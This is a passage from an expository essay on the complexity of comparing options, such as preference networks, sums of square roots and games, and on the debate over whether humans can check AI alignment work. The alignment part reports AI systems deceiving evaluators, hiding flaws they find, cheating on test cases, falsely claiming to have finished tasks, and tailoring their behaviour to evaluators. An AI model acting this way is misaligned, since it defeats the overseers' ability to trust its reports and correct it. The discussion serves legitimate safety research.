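The two dinners differ in all three features. We can change the soup to vegetable, then the wine to red, then the main course to meat, and each step is an improvement, so the second dinner is better. But only two of the six possible orders work, both of which change the soup first. Changing the main course first gives the best dinner of all, so no further change is an improvement. Changing the wine first makes the dinner worse, because red is worse than white with fish soup.

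With eight dinners, one can draw all the improvements by hand. With 50 two-valued features there are about $10^{15}$ dinners, and deciding whether one dominates another is NP-hard even in acyclic networks. *Constrained Optimization with Qualitative Preferences* (Ahmed and Mouhoub, 2021) describes ways to cut down the search, such as ignoring changes that can't matter to the pair being compared, but these don't make every case feasible. For these preferences, comparing two options is therefore hard even though finding the best option and proving that it is best are easy, which is the reverse of the usual claim.

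Networks with cycles are harder still. *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a diner who prefers red wine with meat and meat with red wine, but white wine with fish and fish with white wine. These preferences make sense even though each feature depends on the other. The paper proves that deciding dominance is PSPACE-complete for general networks. One reason to expect this to be harder than NP is that the chains can be extremely long. If a chain of polynomial length always existed when one option dominated another, it would serve as a certificate, so dominance would be in NP and NP would equal PSPACE.

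There is an easier question, which Boutilier and colleagues call an *ordering query*. It asks whether ranking one dinner above another is consistent with the rules, and not whether the rules require it. In an acyclic network, a judge can always find at least one permissible order for two dinners in linear time, by looking for a feature where they differ even though they agree on everything it depends on. Consider these two:

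- meat, vegetable soup and white wine
- fish, vegetable soup and red wine

The first dinner has the better main course, and the preference for main course doesn't depend on the other choices, so the judge may rank the first dinner higher. But no chain of improvements connects the two dinners in either direction. The first breaks both the soup rule and the wine rule, while the second breaks only the rule about the main course, and the network doesn't determine which is worse. The diner might well prefer the second.

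Ordering queries are enough to sort a whole list without contradicting the rules. Boutilier and colleagues suggest that a seller could arrange products for a customer this way. However, a judge can't tell from the list which of two options the customer prefers.

A similar reversal occurs in group decisions. Lukasiewicz and Malizia (2018), in *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets*, consider groups whose members each have an acyclic network, in which short chains exist whenever any do. Suppose one dinner beats another only if everybody prefers it. Deciding whether one given dinner beats another is then NP-complete, but checking whether a dinner beats all the others is easy, because it must be everyone's favourite and a sweep through each person's network shows whether it is. If people's favourites differ, no such dinner exists, and the group would have to accept one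 that no other dinner beats. Checking that no other dinner beats a given one is coNP-complete, as with the packings.

The forward sweep also requires every combination to be available. If dinner has to cost less than €30, the favourite may be too expensive, and there may be several affordable dinners that no other affordable dinner dominates. Ahmed and Mouhoub note that existing algorithms for this version test each new candidate against the best ones found so far, which again requires the hard comparisons. One of their remedies is to ask the user which features matter more until the answers determine a complete ranking.

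The hardness results apply to someone who has only the rules, such as a waiter or an AI system choosing on the diner's behalf. They don't imply that the diner would find it hard to look at two plates and pick one, although people struggle with trade-offs for other reasons.

### Routes of nearly equal length

A judge can also struggle to compare two options despite having an exact formula for their values. Suppose a van drives in straight lines from a depot at (0, 0) to a customer at (8, 4), with one stop on the way. By Pythagoras, the route through (3, 2) has length $\sqrt{13} + \sqrt{29} \approx 8.9907$, and the route through (3, 1) has length $\sqrt{10} + \sqrt{34} \approx 8.9932$. Both are 8.99 to two decimal places, so we need a third to see that the first route is shorter.

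In general, comparing two routes between points with whole-number coordinates means comparing two sums of square roots. The *sum-of-square-roots problem* is to decide, given whole numbers $x_i$ and positive whole numbers $a_i$, whether

$$x_1\sqrt{a_1} + x_2\sqrt{a_2} + \dots + x_n\sqrt{a_n} \ge 0.$$

Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for comparing two sums of square roots. Johannes Blömer found one for the special case of deciding whether the sums are equal. Unlike roots can't cancel, so two sums are equal only if they match once simplified, as with $\sqrt{2} + \sqrt{8} = \sqrt{18}$. When the sums differ, a computer can find the larger one by calculating more and more digits, but how many it might need is an open question.

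Eisenbrand, Haeberle and Singer (2023), in *An improved bound on sums of square roots via the subspace theorem*, outline where the standard guarantee comes from. Take the difference between the two routes,

$$D = \sqrt{13} + \sqrt{29} - \sqrt{10} - \sqrt{34},$$

and change the signs of the last three roots in every possible way. This gives eight numbers, one of which is $D$. When we multiply all eight together the roots disappear, so the product is a whole number. None of the eight is zero, so the product is at least 1 in size. Each of the other seven is smaller than 18, so $D$ must be larger in size than $1/18^7$, or about $1.6 \times 10^{-9}$. We can therefore be sure in advance that about ten decimal places will settle the comparison.

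But every extra root doubles the number of sign patterns, and so roughly doubles the number of digits needed to guarantee an answer. Two different orders for a van's 20 stops have 21 legs each, so if the routes share no legs there are 42 roots. If the routes have a combined length of 100 units, the same argument guarantees an answer only after about 4.4 trillion digits. Far fewer digits may be enough. Nobody has found two sums so close that comparing them takes exponentially many digits, or proved that no such sums exist. Eisenbrand and colleagues improve the guarantee, but their bound contains a constant that the proof doesn't give explicitly.

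Checking an option against a threshold can be hard for the same reason. In the travelling salesman problem with a budget, checking whether a tour is within the budget is easy if the distances are whole numbers in a table. If the towns are points on a map and the distances are exact, the check is itself a sum-of-square-roots problem. Balaji and Datta (2023), in *USSR is in P/poly*, trace the difficulty to Garey, Graham and Johnson, who observed in 1976 that this version of the problem is not obviously in NP.

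Suppose the goal is to connect the depots with the least total length of data cable. To confirm that a network is the shortest, the judge only has to compare single cables, and a cable of length $\sqrt{a}$ is shorter than one of length $\sqrt{b}$ exactly when $a$ is less than $b$. The judge can therefore quickly prove that no network is shorter, but no known polynomial-time method can decide in every case whether the network's exact total length, a sum of square roots, is at most 100 km. *Bounding the Sum of Square Roots via Lattice Reduction* (2009) lists this spanning tree problem among those that theorists can't classify accurately because of square roots.

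The problem was still open in late November 2026, when Elder (2026) called it "longstanding" in *Square-root comparison, Turnpike, and exact semidefinite feasibility*. OpenAI had just published an algorithm for linear programming in which the number of arithmetic steps depends only on the numbers of variables and constraints. Elder explains that this algorithm doesn't settle the problem because it needs exact data, and writing the comparison as a linear program would mean putting the square roots themselves into the data.

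For a long time, PSPACE was the smallest well-known class proven to contain the problem of comparing sums of square roots. Work on arithmetic circuits then placed the problem in the *counting hierarchy*. The basic class in that hierarchy, PP, contains questions of the form "Do more than half of the possible $y$ pass this test?" *∃ℝ ⊆ CH* (Meiburg, 2026) lowers the bound further, showing that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm with an oracle for PP can compare sums of square roots. ChatGPT wrote almost all of the proof. The new bound is still far from P, since PP includes all of NP and coNP.

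Theorists also use the problem of comparing sums of square roots to gauge how hard other problems are. In *Convexity is overrated*, Pak (2026) studies shortest paths along the surface of a four-dimensional polytope, the analogue of a solid with flat faces. Deciding whether the shortest path between two points is no longer than a given length is NP-hard and at least as hard as comparing sums of square roots. Yet a polynomial-time algorithm can find a path at most one per cent longer than the shortest.

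An approximate comparison is enough for most judges. *Bounding the Sum of Square Roots via Lattice Reduction* notes that people can usually compare sums of square roots quickly in practice, and a planner has no reason to care which of two routes is shorter if their lengths differ only in the thirtieth decimal place. The difficulty matters to someone who needs an exact answer in every case, as in a formal proof.

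### Uncertain plans

A planner may be able to tell whether a plan works in any particular set of circumstances without knowing how likely it is to work overall. Suppose a plan depends on 50 suppliers, each of whom delivers on time with probability ½, independently of the others. A formula $F$ is true for the patterns of on-time and late deliveries in which the plan succeeds, and false for the rest. There are $2^{50}$ patterns, and the plan's chance of success is the fraction of them that make $F$ true.

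Deciding which of two such plans is more likely to succeed is PP-complete. To see that it is hard, compare the plan with tossing a coin. The plan is better exactly when more than half of the patterns make $F$ true, and deciding this for arbitrary formulas is the standard PP-complete problem. To see that the comparison is no harder than PP, imagine an algorithm that picks plan A or plan B at random, simulates it once, and answers "yes" if it picked A and A succeeded, or if it picked B and B failed. Its chance of answering "yes" is

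$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(A) + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 - \Pr(B)\bigr) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\Pr(A) - \Pr(B)\bigr),$$

where $\Pr(A)$ and $\Pr(B)$ are the two plans' chances of success. This is more than half exactly when A is the better plan.

Even comparing a plan with a nearly hopeless one is NP-hard. Suppose plan B succeeds only if 51 coin tosses all come up heads, which has probability $1/2^{51}$. If at least one pattern of deliveries makes $F$ true, plan A succeeds with probability at least $1/2^{50}$ and is better. Otherwise plan A never succeeds and is worse. So a judge who could make this comparison could solve satisfiability.

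These proofs rely on tiny differences in probability. If plan A succeeds 60% of the time and plan B 50%, then 1,000 simulated runs of each will identify the better plan more than 99.99% of the time, provided the simulator is accurate. Detecting a difference of $1/2^{50}$ in their chances of success would take around $10^{30}$ runs.

### Plans and games that go on for a long time

Comparisons can be hard even without uncertainty. In a STRIPS planning problem, a list of true-or-false facts describes the world, and each action has preconditions and fixed effects. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether any sequence of actions reaches a goal is PSPACE-complete. Goldsmith and colleagues derived their result about preferences from such problems by treating each improving change as an action.

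A judge can compare two complete written plans by following each one to its end. Comparing two first actions is much harder. Suppose one action earns €1 million for certain, while the other leads into a planning problem that pays €2 million if the planner reaches the goal and nothing otherwise. The second is better exactly when the goal is reachable, so this comparison is PSPACE-hard. A complete plan might also be too long to follow. Moving a tower of 20 discs in the Towers of Hanoi puzzle takes at least 1,048,575 moves, and each further disc roughly doubles that number.

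In games, the value of a move also depends on the opponent's replies. Suppose two players take turns setting the variables of a formula, and the first player wins if the formula ends up true. Deciding whether the first player can force a win is PSPACE-complete. If a judge could always tell which of two moves is at least as good for the player whose turn it is, it could play perfectly for both sides, setting one variable at a time, and the result would show whether the first player can force a win. This argument extends Selman's by adding an opponent. A fast way to compare moves would therefore show that P equals PSPACE, and so that P equals NP.

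The proof that comparing chess positions is hard doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding whether White can force a win takes exponential time when chess is generalised to an $n \times n$ board with correspondingly more pieces. A judge that could quickly compare any two positions could also decide this quickly, by comparing the given position with one that has only the two kings left, which is a draw. White can force a win exactly when the given position is better for White than the draw. So no polynomial-time algorithm can compare positions correctly in every case. Ordinary chess has a fixed board, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly, and chess programs compare moves very well without working out every continuation.

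*The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) studies games that involve chance and simultaneous moves. For a player trying to reach a goal, the value of the game is the highest probability of success that the player can guarantee, or come arbitrarily close to guaranteeing. Deciding exactly whether this value is at least a given number $\alpha$ is at least as hard as comparing sums of square roots. But if we know that the value is either at least $\alpha$ or at most $\alpha - \varepsilon$, both possible answers have short certificates based on the players' strategies. A proposer could then supply a strategy, and the judge could check the claim without searching for one.

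### What makes a comparison cheap

Comparing two options is easiest when the judge can compute the value of each finished option, as the planner's spreadsheet does for delivery networks. A formula isn't always enough, because two values can be so close that telling them apart takes many digits, as in the square-root example. A judge who can ignore differences below some margin needs only a few digits. Ignoring small differences also makes it practical to compare uncertain plans by simulation.

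Comparison is also easier when the options differ in only a few parts and the shared parts cancel out. If two routes are the same except for two legs, the judge only has to compare four square roots, however long the routes are. *On comparing sums of square roots of small integers* notes that this comparison takes polynomial time when the number of roots is fixed. Similarly, a single rule is enough to choose between two dinners that differ only in the wine. Shared parts don't always cancel, however. Moving one depot could change which customers the other seven serve, and then the planner has to price both networks in full.

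A small difference between two options also doesn't make them easy to compare if most of the consequences are still to come. The two formulas we gave the selector differed only in the value of one variable, but comparing them required knowing whether anyone could complete either one successfully. When the consequences end soon, the judge can work through them all. In a game where each player has 30 possible moves per turn, the next two moves can go 900 ways, but the next ten can go about $6 \times 10^{14}$ ways.

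## The dispute over whether checking AI work is easier than doing it

Researchers argue about whether verification is easier than generation largely because many of them hope to delegate their own work to AI. *Alignment* research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A common plan is to have AI systems do most of this research, including making their more capable successors safe, while people check the results. If checking the research takes much less effort and skill than doing it, the plan could go well. Otherwise, people might approve a method that only looks sound and use it to build a system they can't control.

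The best-known exchanges are between John Wentworth and Paul Christiano. Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks the claim that checking AI work is easier than doing it fails where it matters most, while Christiano defends it. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, previously led alignment work at OpenAI, and helped invent both AI debate and training on human preferences.

### Programs that halt

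Wentworth first traces the belief that checking is easier than solving to people who study P and NP. They learn that a solution to some equations is easier to check than to find, and they conclude that checking is easier in general. But NP is defined as the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the lesson is only that checking is easier than solving among problems that are easy to check, which Wentworth calls "rather a less impressive claim".

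Wentworth gives an example from outside NP in which verification is harder than generation. It is easy to write a program that halts, such as one that prints "hello" and stops, but Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it halts.

Several people objected that comparing these two tasks is unfair, because the writer picks one convenient program while the checker has to cope with any program. One commenter suggested giving both the same program, so that the writer has to find a proof that the program halts or report that there is none. Checking then can't be harder than generating, because the checker can ignore the proof it receives and run the writer's method itself.

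Another commenter gave an example that doesn't involve uncomputability. A person can produce a number with exactly two prime factors by multiplying two primes, such as 101 and 103. Someone who receives only the result, 10,403, has to search for the factors to check it, and the search can become infeasible when the number has hundreds of digits. But the person who made the number can send the factors along as a certificate, which makes the check easy.

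Christiano's own reply is that a judge can reject work that is too hard to check and ask for something clearer, which doesn't require certificates. Suppose a customer asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Making one is easy, because the maker can aim for twelve inches. Deciding whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies would take very precise instruments and some philosophical clarity about what "tall" means, but the customer can just ask for a taller pile. Similarly, a judge who asked for a program that halts can send back one that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic, since nobody can be sure whether it will ever find one.

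A judge who rejects every unclear case is no longer answering Wentworth's question. For instance, the judge could run each program for a minute and accept only those that halt in that time. This test rejects many programs that would have halted later, but it never accepts one that runs forever. It is good enough for someone who needs any halting program, but little use to someone who has to decide whether a particular existing program halts.

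Wentworth thinks borderline cases are irrelevant. On this view, checking is hard when there may be an adversary, because the judge's method then has to work on every input. An adversary would look for a pile that seems to be twelve inches tall but isn't, rather than one visibly close to six inches, so the judge would see no reason to ask again.

Christiano answers that the halting theorem doesn't show that such disguises exist. Somebody might write a program that obviously seems to run forever but contains a hidden trick that makes it stop. Christiano strongly expects that someone else could then point out the trick, and the judge would no longer think it obvious that the program runs forever. This reply changes the set-up by giving the judge a helper.

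### Confirming one flaw and ruling out the rest

Christiano thinks most people get the intuition that checking work is easier than doing it from everyday experience, not complexity theory. It is easier to review a paper than to write one. Investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. People can tell that software is useful to them without being able to write it.

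Wentworth replies that reviewing is easier only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything. If missing an error carried a death sentence, he argues, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. Christiano answers that under the same penalty nobody would be competent to write papers either. On fraud, Wentworth says that investigators have the easier job only if they are allowed to miss much of it, and Christiano replies that delegating to AI requires only a meaningful chance of getting caught. That seems right when people can repair the damage from missed cases, but it is less reassuring if a single missed case could be irreversible.

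Computer security is a harder example for Christiano, who agrees that verifying arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software. "This code is secure" means

$$\text{for every attack } a:\quad a \text{ fails}.$$

Checking whether code is secure is a threshold check, but it has the same logical form as an optimality check: code is secure only if it withstands every attack, just as an option is best only if no alternative beats it. A defender has to examine the whole program for weaknesses, even though an attacker can put all their effort into hiding just one.

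Christiano responds by applying the slogan a second time. Finding a security flaw may be extremely hard, but confirming one that has been found is usually quick. People will have AI systems to search for flaws, so they only need to confirm what those systems report.

A commenter objected that confirming flaws one at a time never establishes that none remain. An AI system reports a problem, people fix it, the system reports another, and so on. People want to know that the code does exactly what they intended, and this process doesn't prove that. The commenter added that repairs can conflict. For example, it's trivial to design a medical test with no false positives, or one with no false negatives, but much harder to avoid both.

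A search that finds no flaws is still some evidence that there are none, and the strength of that evidence depends on how reliable the searcher is. Suppose a program has ten flaws and an AI system finds each one with probability 90%, independently. It finds all ten only about 35% of the time. Three independent searches would together find them all about 99% of the time, but if all three systems overlook the same flaws, the figure stays at 35%. A system could also deliberately not report a flaw it finds, which is one reason for proposals to set AI systems against each other.

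### Counterexamples that nobody would notice

Christiano asked Wentworth for a piece of software with a vulnerability that is hard to confirm even after someone has pointed it out. Wentworth replied that if such cases existed, people would mostly fail to notice them, and would struggle to verify one even if somebody presented it. So the lack of known examples is very weak evidence that they are rare.

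Christiano suggested several ways to test this position. Researchers can look for flaws that take an hour to confirm, then ten hours, then a hundred, and see how common each kind is. They can also ask people to construct hard cases. In some fields, a claim can be tested even if nobody follows the argument for it. For example, if Alice describes a vulnerability and nobody understands her reasoning, she can show that it is real by breaking into the system.

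Christiano had also looked at results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves. Laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. This supports his claim about confirming flaws, at least for flaws made by people. It doesn't show that anyone would have found the tricks unprompted, which the contestants were trying to prevent.

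Wentworth offered jury trials as indirect evidence on the other side. Juries are notoriously unreliable, which suggests that a lawyer can point out a real error in an opponent's case and still fail to convince an ordinary person. A commenter doubted this because juries can go wrong for other reasons. To support Wentworth's conclusion, juries would have to be unreliable at judging the arguments they hear, not just reach verdicts that don't match the facts of the case.

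### Choosing a refrigerator

In the 2024 post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces most disagreements with Christiano about AI to this one. Wentworth expects that close research into almost any object around the house, such as the keyboard, chair or refrigerator, would reveal faults well worth paying to remove. A badly placed screen, for instance, makes people hold their necks at an awkward angle, but the pain comes hours later, when the cause is no longer obvious. Buyers don't notice such faults, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. Wentworth predicts that alignment research done by AI systems will be bad in similarly hard-to-notice ways.

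A commenter who shares much of Christiano's outlook replied that this answers a different claim, since the slogan is that checking is easier than making, not that it is easy. Hidden faults in a refrigerator are evidence against the slogan only if the buyer could build a better refrigerator more easily than notice the faults. Another commenter could tell that a water bottle was watertight without knowing how to make one. Others thought the post misdescribed Christiano. One of them said that Christiano considers it hard to verify whether someone is good at their job and hires well for that reason.

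In reply, Wentworth narrowed the argument to safety. Buyers can safely outsource the properties of a product that are easy to check. But if an AI system has even one property that is both hard to check and necessary for people to survive, people can't safely outsource making it safe. Wentworth's candidates for such a property include whether the system is strategically deceiving people and whether it will build another AI.

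A defender of Christiano's side answered that strategic deception covers many behaviours, some of which people can detect. If a training method keeps producing the simple kinds, its developers can stop using it until they understand it better. The remaining worry is that they might remove all the deception they know how to detect and see reassuring evidence until the system fails.

The refrigerator came up again when a commenter asked whether AI systems would have to solve problems outside NP. Wentworth answered that most real problems are outside NP and gave the example of choosing the refrigerator that is "best for me (according to my own long-term values)". Nobody can write down a test that a refrigerator passes exactly when this is true. Even a perfect physical simulation of the buyer wouldn't help, because neither what people say they want nor what they choose is the same as their long-term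 values. (A proof that one model is best would have to make assumptions about those values too.)

One reply was that this confuses two meanings of "problem". In complexity theory, a problem is a precisely stated computational task. Counting the assignments that satisfy a formula is such a task. It is hard, but there is a method, which is to try every assignment and count the ones that work. Nobody can describe a method for choosing the best refrigerator, even a slow one, because nobody has specified the task. If the buyer could write down a fast function that gave each refrigerator its value, a computer could evaluate every model in the shop and pick the best, and the problem would be in P.

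This reply seems correct, but it doesn't improve the buyer's position. It also limits what the results about packings and delivery networks can contribute here, because they all rely on the value function $v$. Without $v$, the buyer can't compare even two refrigerators by long-term values, so this is not a case where comparing two options is easy but checking that one is the best is hard.

In another of Wentworth's examples, the task is clear but information is missing. A hundred workers each make one part of an expensive product that works only if every part does. When the product fails, the worker who made the backup yellow connector knows exactly what the connector was supposed to do, but can't tell whether it caused the failure without a large and costly investigation.

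### Counting the convincing proposals

Wentworth has also argued that it is easier to write a proposal that fools people than one that works. Consider every possible ten-page document. Let $L$ be the number that a given evaluator would accept as a good alignment proposal, and let $G$ be the number of those that really are good. The documents in $G$ have to meet all the conditions for $L$ and a further, complicated one. Wentworth's rule of thumb is that in a large space of possibilities each such condition shrinks the number of candidates exponentially. For example, if being good meant passing 20 independent tests, and half of the convincing documents passed each one, then

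$$\frac{G}{L} = \frac{1}{2^{20}} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

Christiano objected that the argument applies equally to human authors. It would imply that almost everything a person writes to look like good alignment work is persuasive and bad, which Christiano considers "kind of true and kind of not true". Christiano also found it suspicious that the conclusion hardly depends on how clever the evaluator is, and thinks a better way to estimate the risk is to imagine delegating the work to sociopathic people, or to people with somewhat different strengths.

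The argument is weakest where it moves from counting documents to predicting which one a proposer will write, because nobody picks a convincing document at random. Suppose there are a million convincing bad proposals for every good one, but a particular proposer is ten million times as likely to write any given good proposal as any given bad one. Then the odds are ten to one that its convincing proposal is good. Judging whether a convincing proposal is likely to be good therefore requires some account of how the proposer works, as well as the count.

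Wentworth's answer was about how people and AI systems arrive at proposals. People who write their own proposals can observe some of their own thinking, so they can trust the process as well as the result. An AI system may think very differently, and could find it easier to make up reasoning that people can understand than to reason that way from the start.

Christiano thinks the time available for evaluation matters a great deal. If an evaluator takes only a quick look, fooling them is obviously easier than doing good work. But Christiano expects good work to soon become the easier way to succeed when the evaluation is long and well-informed critics point out holes. Christiano summarized Wentworth's view as "evaluation is no easier than generation until the evaluator is almost perfect" and called that obviously wrong. Wentworth agreed that this was the crux of their disagreement.

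Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, point out that training an AI system on human approval removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the ones they don't. AI systems also make mistakes that no human reviewer would look for. For example, a system might save a test for hidden disloyalty in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Cheating is common on hard tasks. When given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues add that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but they expect this to become more difficult as tasks get harder.

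### Leike's strong and weak claims

Jan Leike, who has led alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic, joined the same discussion in 2022 and separated two claims that both sides had been calling "evaluation is easier".

The strong claim is that unaided people can tell good alignment proposals from bad ones, or at least never accept a bad one. Leike thinks that accepting no bad proposals matters much more than recognising every good one, because an AI system can always produce more proposals. Suppose it writes 1,000, of which 50 are good, and a human judge recognises only one in ten of the good ones. If the judge accepts no bad proposals, the result is five good ones. If the judge also accepts 1% of the bad ones, that adds about ten bad proposals, so most of the accepted proposals are bad. Producing ten times as many proposals would multiply both numbers by ten, leaving the proportion of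 bad ones the same.

Leike thought that if the strong claim were true, training on human judgements should be enough to align the first AI systems that can do useful alignment research. Leike considered the claim unlikely, but did not rule it out for those first systems.

The weak claim is that people with AI help are better at evaluating proposals than at producing them. Leike was fairly optimistic about this claim. Wentworth's observation that people are easy to fool doesn't refute it, because it allows for flaws that no unaided person would find. But the claim is only about relative ability, so it could be true and people with AI help could still accept a dangerous proposal.

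By January 2026 Leike was more optimistic about alignment overall, but for a different reason. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike reports that Anthropic spent much of 2025 trying to improve oversight of "hard fuzzy tasks", which have no clear test of success, and made little progress. Leike hopes that researchers can turn much of alignment into work with a measurable result, such as how often one AI system can provoke another into misbehaving. Leike also notes that people will still be able to read and understand the work of an AI researcher about as capable as they are.

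Some evidence supports the part about measurable work. In 2026 Anthropic tested AI agents on reducing ten kinds of misbehaviour in a model, including deception and flattery. The agents' methods did better than ideas from experienced researchers, and the best one also worked on a model 4.5 times as large. The task was well suited to agents because they could score each attempt. The result is weaker evidence about whether they could choose the right thing to score.

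Bowkis and colleagues also point out that results that are individually sound can be hard to combine. They imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new AI system is safe. Suppose each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the papers are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. If they all depend on the same assumption, which has a 20% chance of being false, the chance is 20%. A reviewer could check every paper correctly and still be far too confident in the conclusion.

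### Safe designs and secure ciphers

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, sorted the tasks in alignment by the complexity classes that Irving and colleagues had used in their model of debate. The sorting also involves $\Sigma_2^p$, which contains questions of the form "is there a $y$ such that for every $z$…". In $\Pi_2^p$, "for every" comes before "there is".

| Task | Class Dai suggests |
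|---|---|
| Confirm that a reported flaw in a design is a flaw | P |
| Build an AI system that is not aligned | P, or at most NP |
| Check whether a design has a flaw, or has none | NP or coNP |
| Find a design that comes with a clear argument that it is aligned | NP |
| Design an AI system that is aligned | $\Sigma_2^p$ |
| Show that an aligned AI system is impossible | $\Pi_2^p$ |

To design an aligned system, someone has to find a design $d$ such that no possible $f$ is a flaw in $d$:

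$$\text{there is a } d \text{ such that for every } f:\quad f \text{ is not a flaw in } d.$$

Requiring a clear argument along with the design puts the task back in NP, because the two together form a certificate that a judge can check. However, some aligned designs may have no such argument, and the judge has to reject them. Christiano's customer accepts the same drawback by refusing any pile that is hard to measure.

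Dai compared this with how cryptographers work. Individual researchers find flaws in ciphers (NP). Nobody knows how to prove that an ordinary cipher is secure (coNP), so people rely on many experts having tried and failed to break it. Governments run contests that involve the whole field to design a fast cipher with no flaws ($\Sigma_2^p$). The question of whether every cipher above a certain speed must be insecure ($\Pi_2^p$) remains open.

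A co-author on the debate paper replied cautiously that when a design is impossible, there is often, but not always, an argument that explains why. The co-author also said it was unclear whether NP problems are easier in practice than $\Sigma_2^p$ ones, since both classes contain problems that nobody can solve, and people who succeed rely on some special structure in the particular case. Dai's table can therefore show why "this is a flaw" and "there is no flaw" are different kinds of claim, but not how hard either will be for a real AI system.

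Dai and Christiano later disagreed about what the history of ciphers shows. Christiano thought there was "basically no question" that recognising a good cipher is easier than inventing one. Dai guessed that designing the standard cipher AES had taken perhaps a tenth of the effort that went into discovering what attacks a cipher has to withstand. Dai argued that if researchers learned to recognise a secure cipher, finding one would be trivial compared with all the work that came before.

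The two sides may be counting different work. Assessing a new cipher could well be easier than creating one, given what cryptographers already know about attacks. Dai also counts the decades spent acquiring that knowledge. Alignment research is much younger than cryptography, so it has had less time to build up such knowledge.

More recently, Dai has worried about problems that judges don't know to look for. *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) calls a problem *legible* if company leaders and governments can understand it. They are then unlikely to deploy an AI system until the problem appears solved. An *illegible* problem is obscure or falls in a common blind spot, so they might deploy the system anyway. Their threshold check could work perfectly for every problem on their list and still miss an important one that isn't on it. *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, a list Dai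 published the same month, includes the need for AI systems to be good at philosophy if they are to help with safety research.

### Which research people can evaluate

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), asks which parts of the work people can judge. A reader can judge a string theory textbook by examining the book itself, or by considering how the professors who wrote it work and whether they are trying to get things right. Colleagues usually rely on both. There is less reason to assume that an AI system is doing its best, so more depends on examining the work itself.

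Carlsmith then divides research by the tools available for evaluating it:

- In "number go up" work, there is a clear score, such as how well a model predicts text.
- In normal science, people interpret results and argue about them, but they can run further experiments or check the mathematics. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging such work.
- In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can only think and argue. Their record is much weaker, and disagreements can last for centuries.

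Much alignment research is normal science, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about having AI systems do that part. Carlsmith's plan is to automate it first, then use the automated research to test better ways of evaluating the conceptual part. Carlsmith quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, as saying that people had argued for ten years about whether to believe Yudkowsky or Christiano on alignment without settling it. That dispute was between two honest humans, whereas an AI system would not be human and might be dishonest.

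Wentworth responded that normal science depends on conceptual work too. While looking up how quickly nerve cells reabsorb the chemicals they release, Wentworth found figures of about one millisecond and about ten milliseconds. Repeating the experiments would only give the same two numbers, so someone had to notice an assumption that no paper stated. Wentworth thinks the lower figure measures how long the chemical takes to leave the gap between the cells, and that most of it drifts away without being reabsorbed.

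Carlsmith agreed that having this idea takes conceptual thinking, but replied that it still counts as normal science because an experiment could test it once someone had suggested it. Wentworth's answer returns to the dispute about flaws. Wentworth can usually verify an AI system's report that a paper is missing a key idea if the system names the idea, but has no way to confirm that nothing is missing when the system reports that the paper is fine.

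Carlsmith and Wentworth were closer to agreement by the end of the exchange than at the start. Carlsmith pointed out that the same difficulty would hold back biology and research on making AI more capable, so companies have strong commercial reasons to solve it. Wentworth roughly agreed, but wasn't sure that anything like current training methods would solve it.

*Anti-Slop Interventions?*, a 2025 post by Abram Demski, reports Wentworth's view that the most likely route to disaster is AI "slop" (work that looks fine but isn't) rather than a deliberate plot. Wentworth expected the same AI systems to make checkable breakthroughs in other fields but produce slop in alignment, because training rewards whatever evaluators approve of. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with computer-checkable proofs, fits the prediction about breakthroughs. Leike's report of little progress on fuzzy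 tasks is compatible with the prediction about slop, but it is far from proof that AI systems will fail at alignment.

Christiano defends the claim that checking AI work is easier than doing it, but he has never promised that delegation will be safe. In a November 2026 interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he expects better grading of AI work to help for the next few generations of models, but gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs 2026) reports a remark from lectures Christiano gave in Toronto the same month, that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator wants. This makes any kind of check less informative.

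### Which judgement each side has in mind

Christiano mostly defends threshold checks in which the judge may reject anything unclear and can get help finding flaws. The judge doesn't have to classify every possible option correctly, as long as some acceptable ones are easy to recognise. The reply that a refrigerator's hidden faults matter only if the buyer could build a better one relies on comparing the refrigerator with the best one the buyer could build.

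Wentworth also discusses threshold checks when the subject is safety, but the threshold is "no fatal flaw", and confirming that means ruling out every possible flaw. The check therefore has the form of an optimality check, even though nobody is asking for the best design. Checking that a refrigerator is best by the buyer's long-term values is an actual optimality check, and it is harder still because there is no agreed way to assign values. Dai's table separates confirming a flaw from showing that there are none, and Christiano and Wentworth most often talk past each other on this distinction.

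Both of Leike's claims concern threshold checks, in which a judge decides whether to accept a proposal, but they differ in how much help the judge gets. Carlsmith's "number go up" research relies on scoring, while conceptual research requires the judge to make a threshold check by argument alone. Preference training depends on judges choosing between two AI-written proposals, but almost nobody in this dispute asks how well they can do so.

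## How accurately people and models compare two options

For about a century, psychologists have studied how people choose between two things, and computer scientists now run similar tests on language models. Most of these studies use ordinary pairs, meaning that nobody chose or wrote the options to mislead the judge.

### Turning choices into a scale

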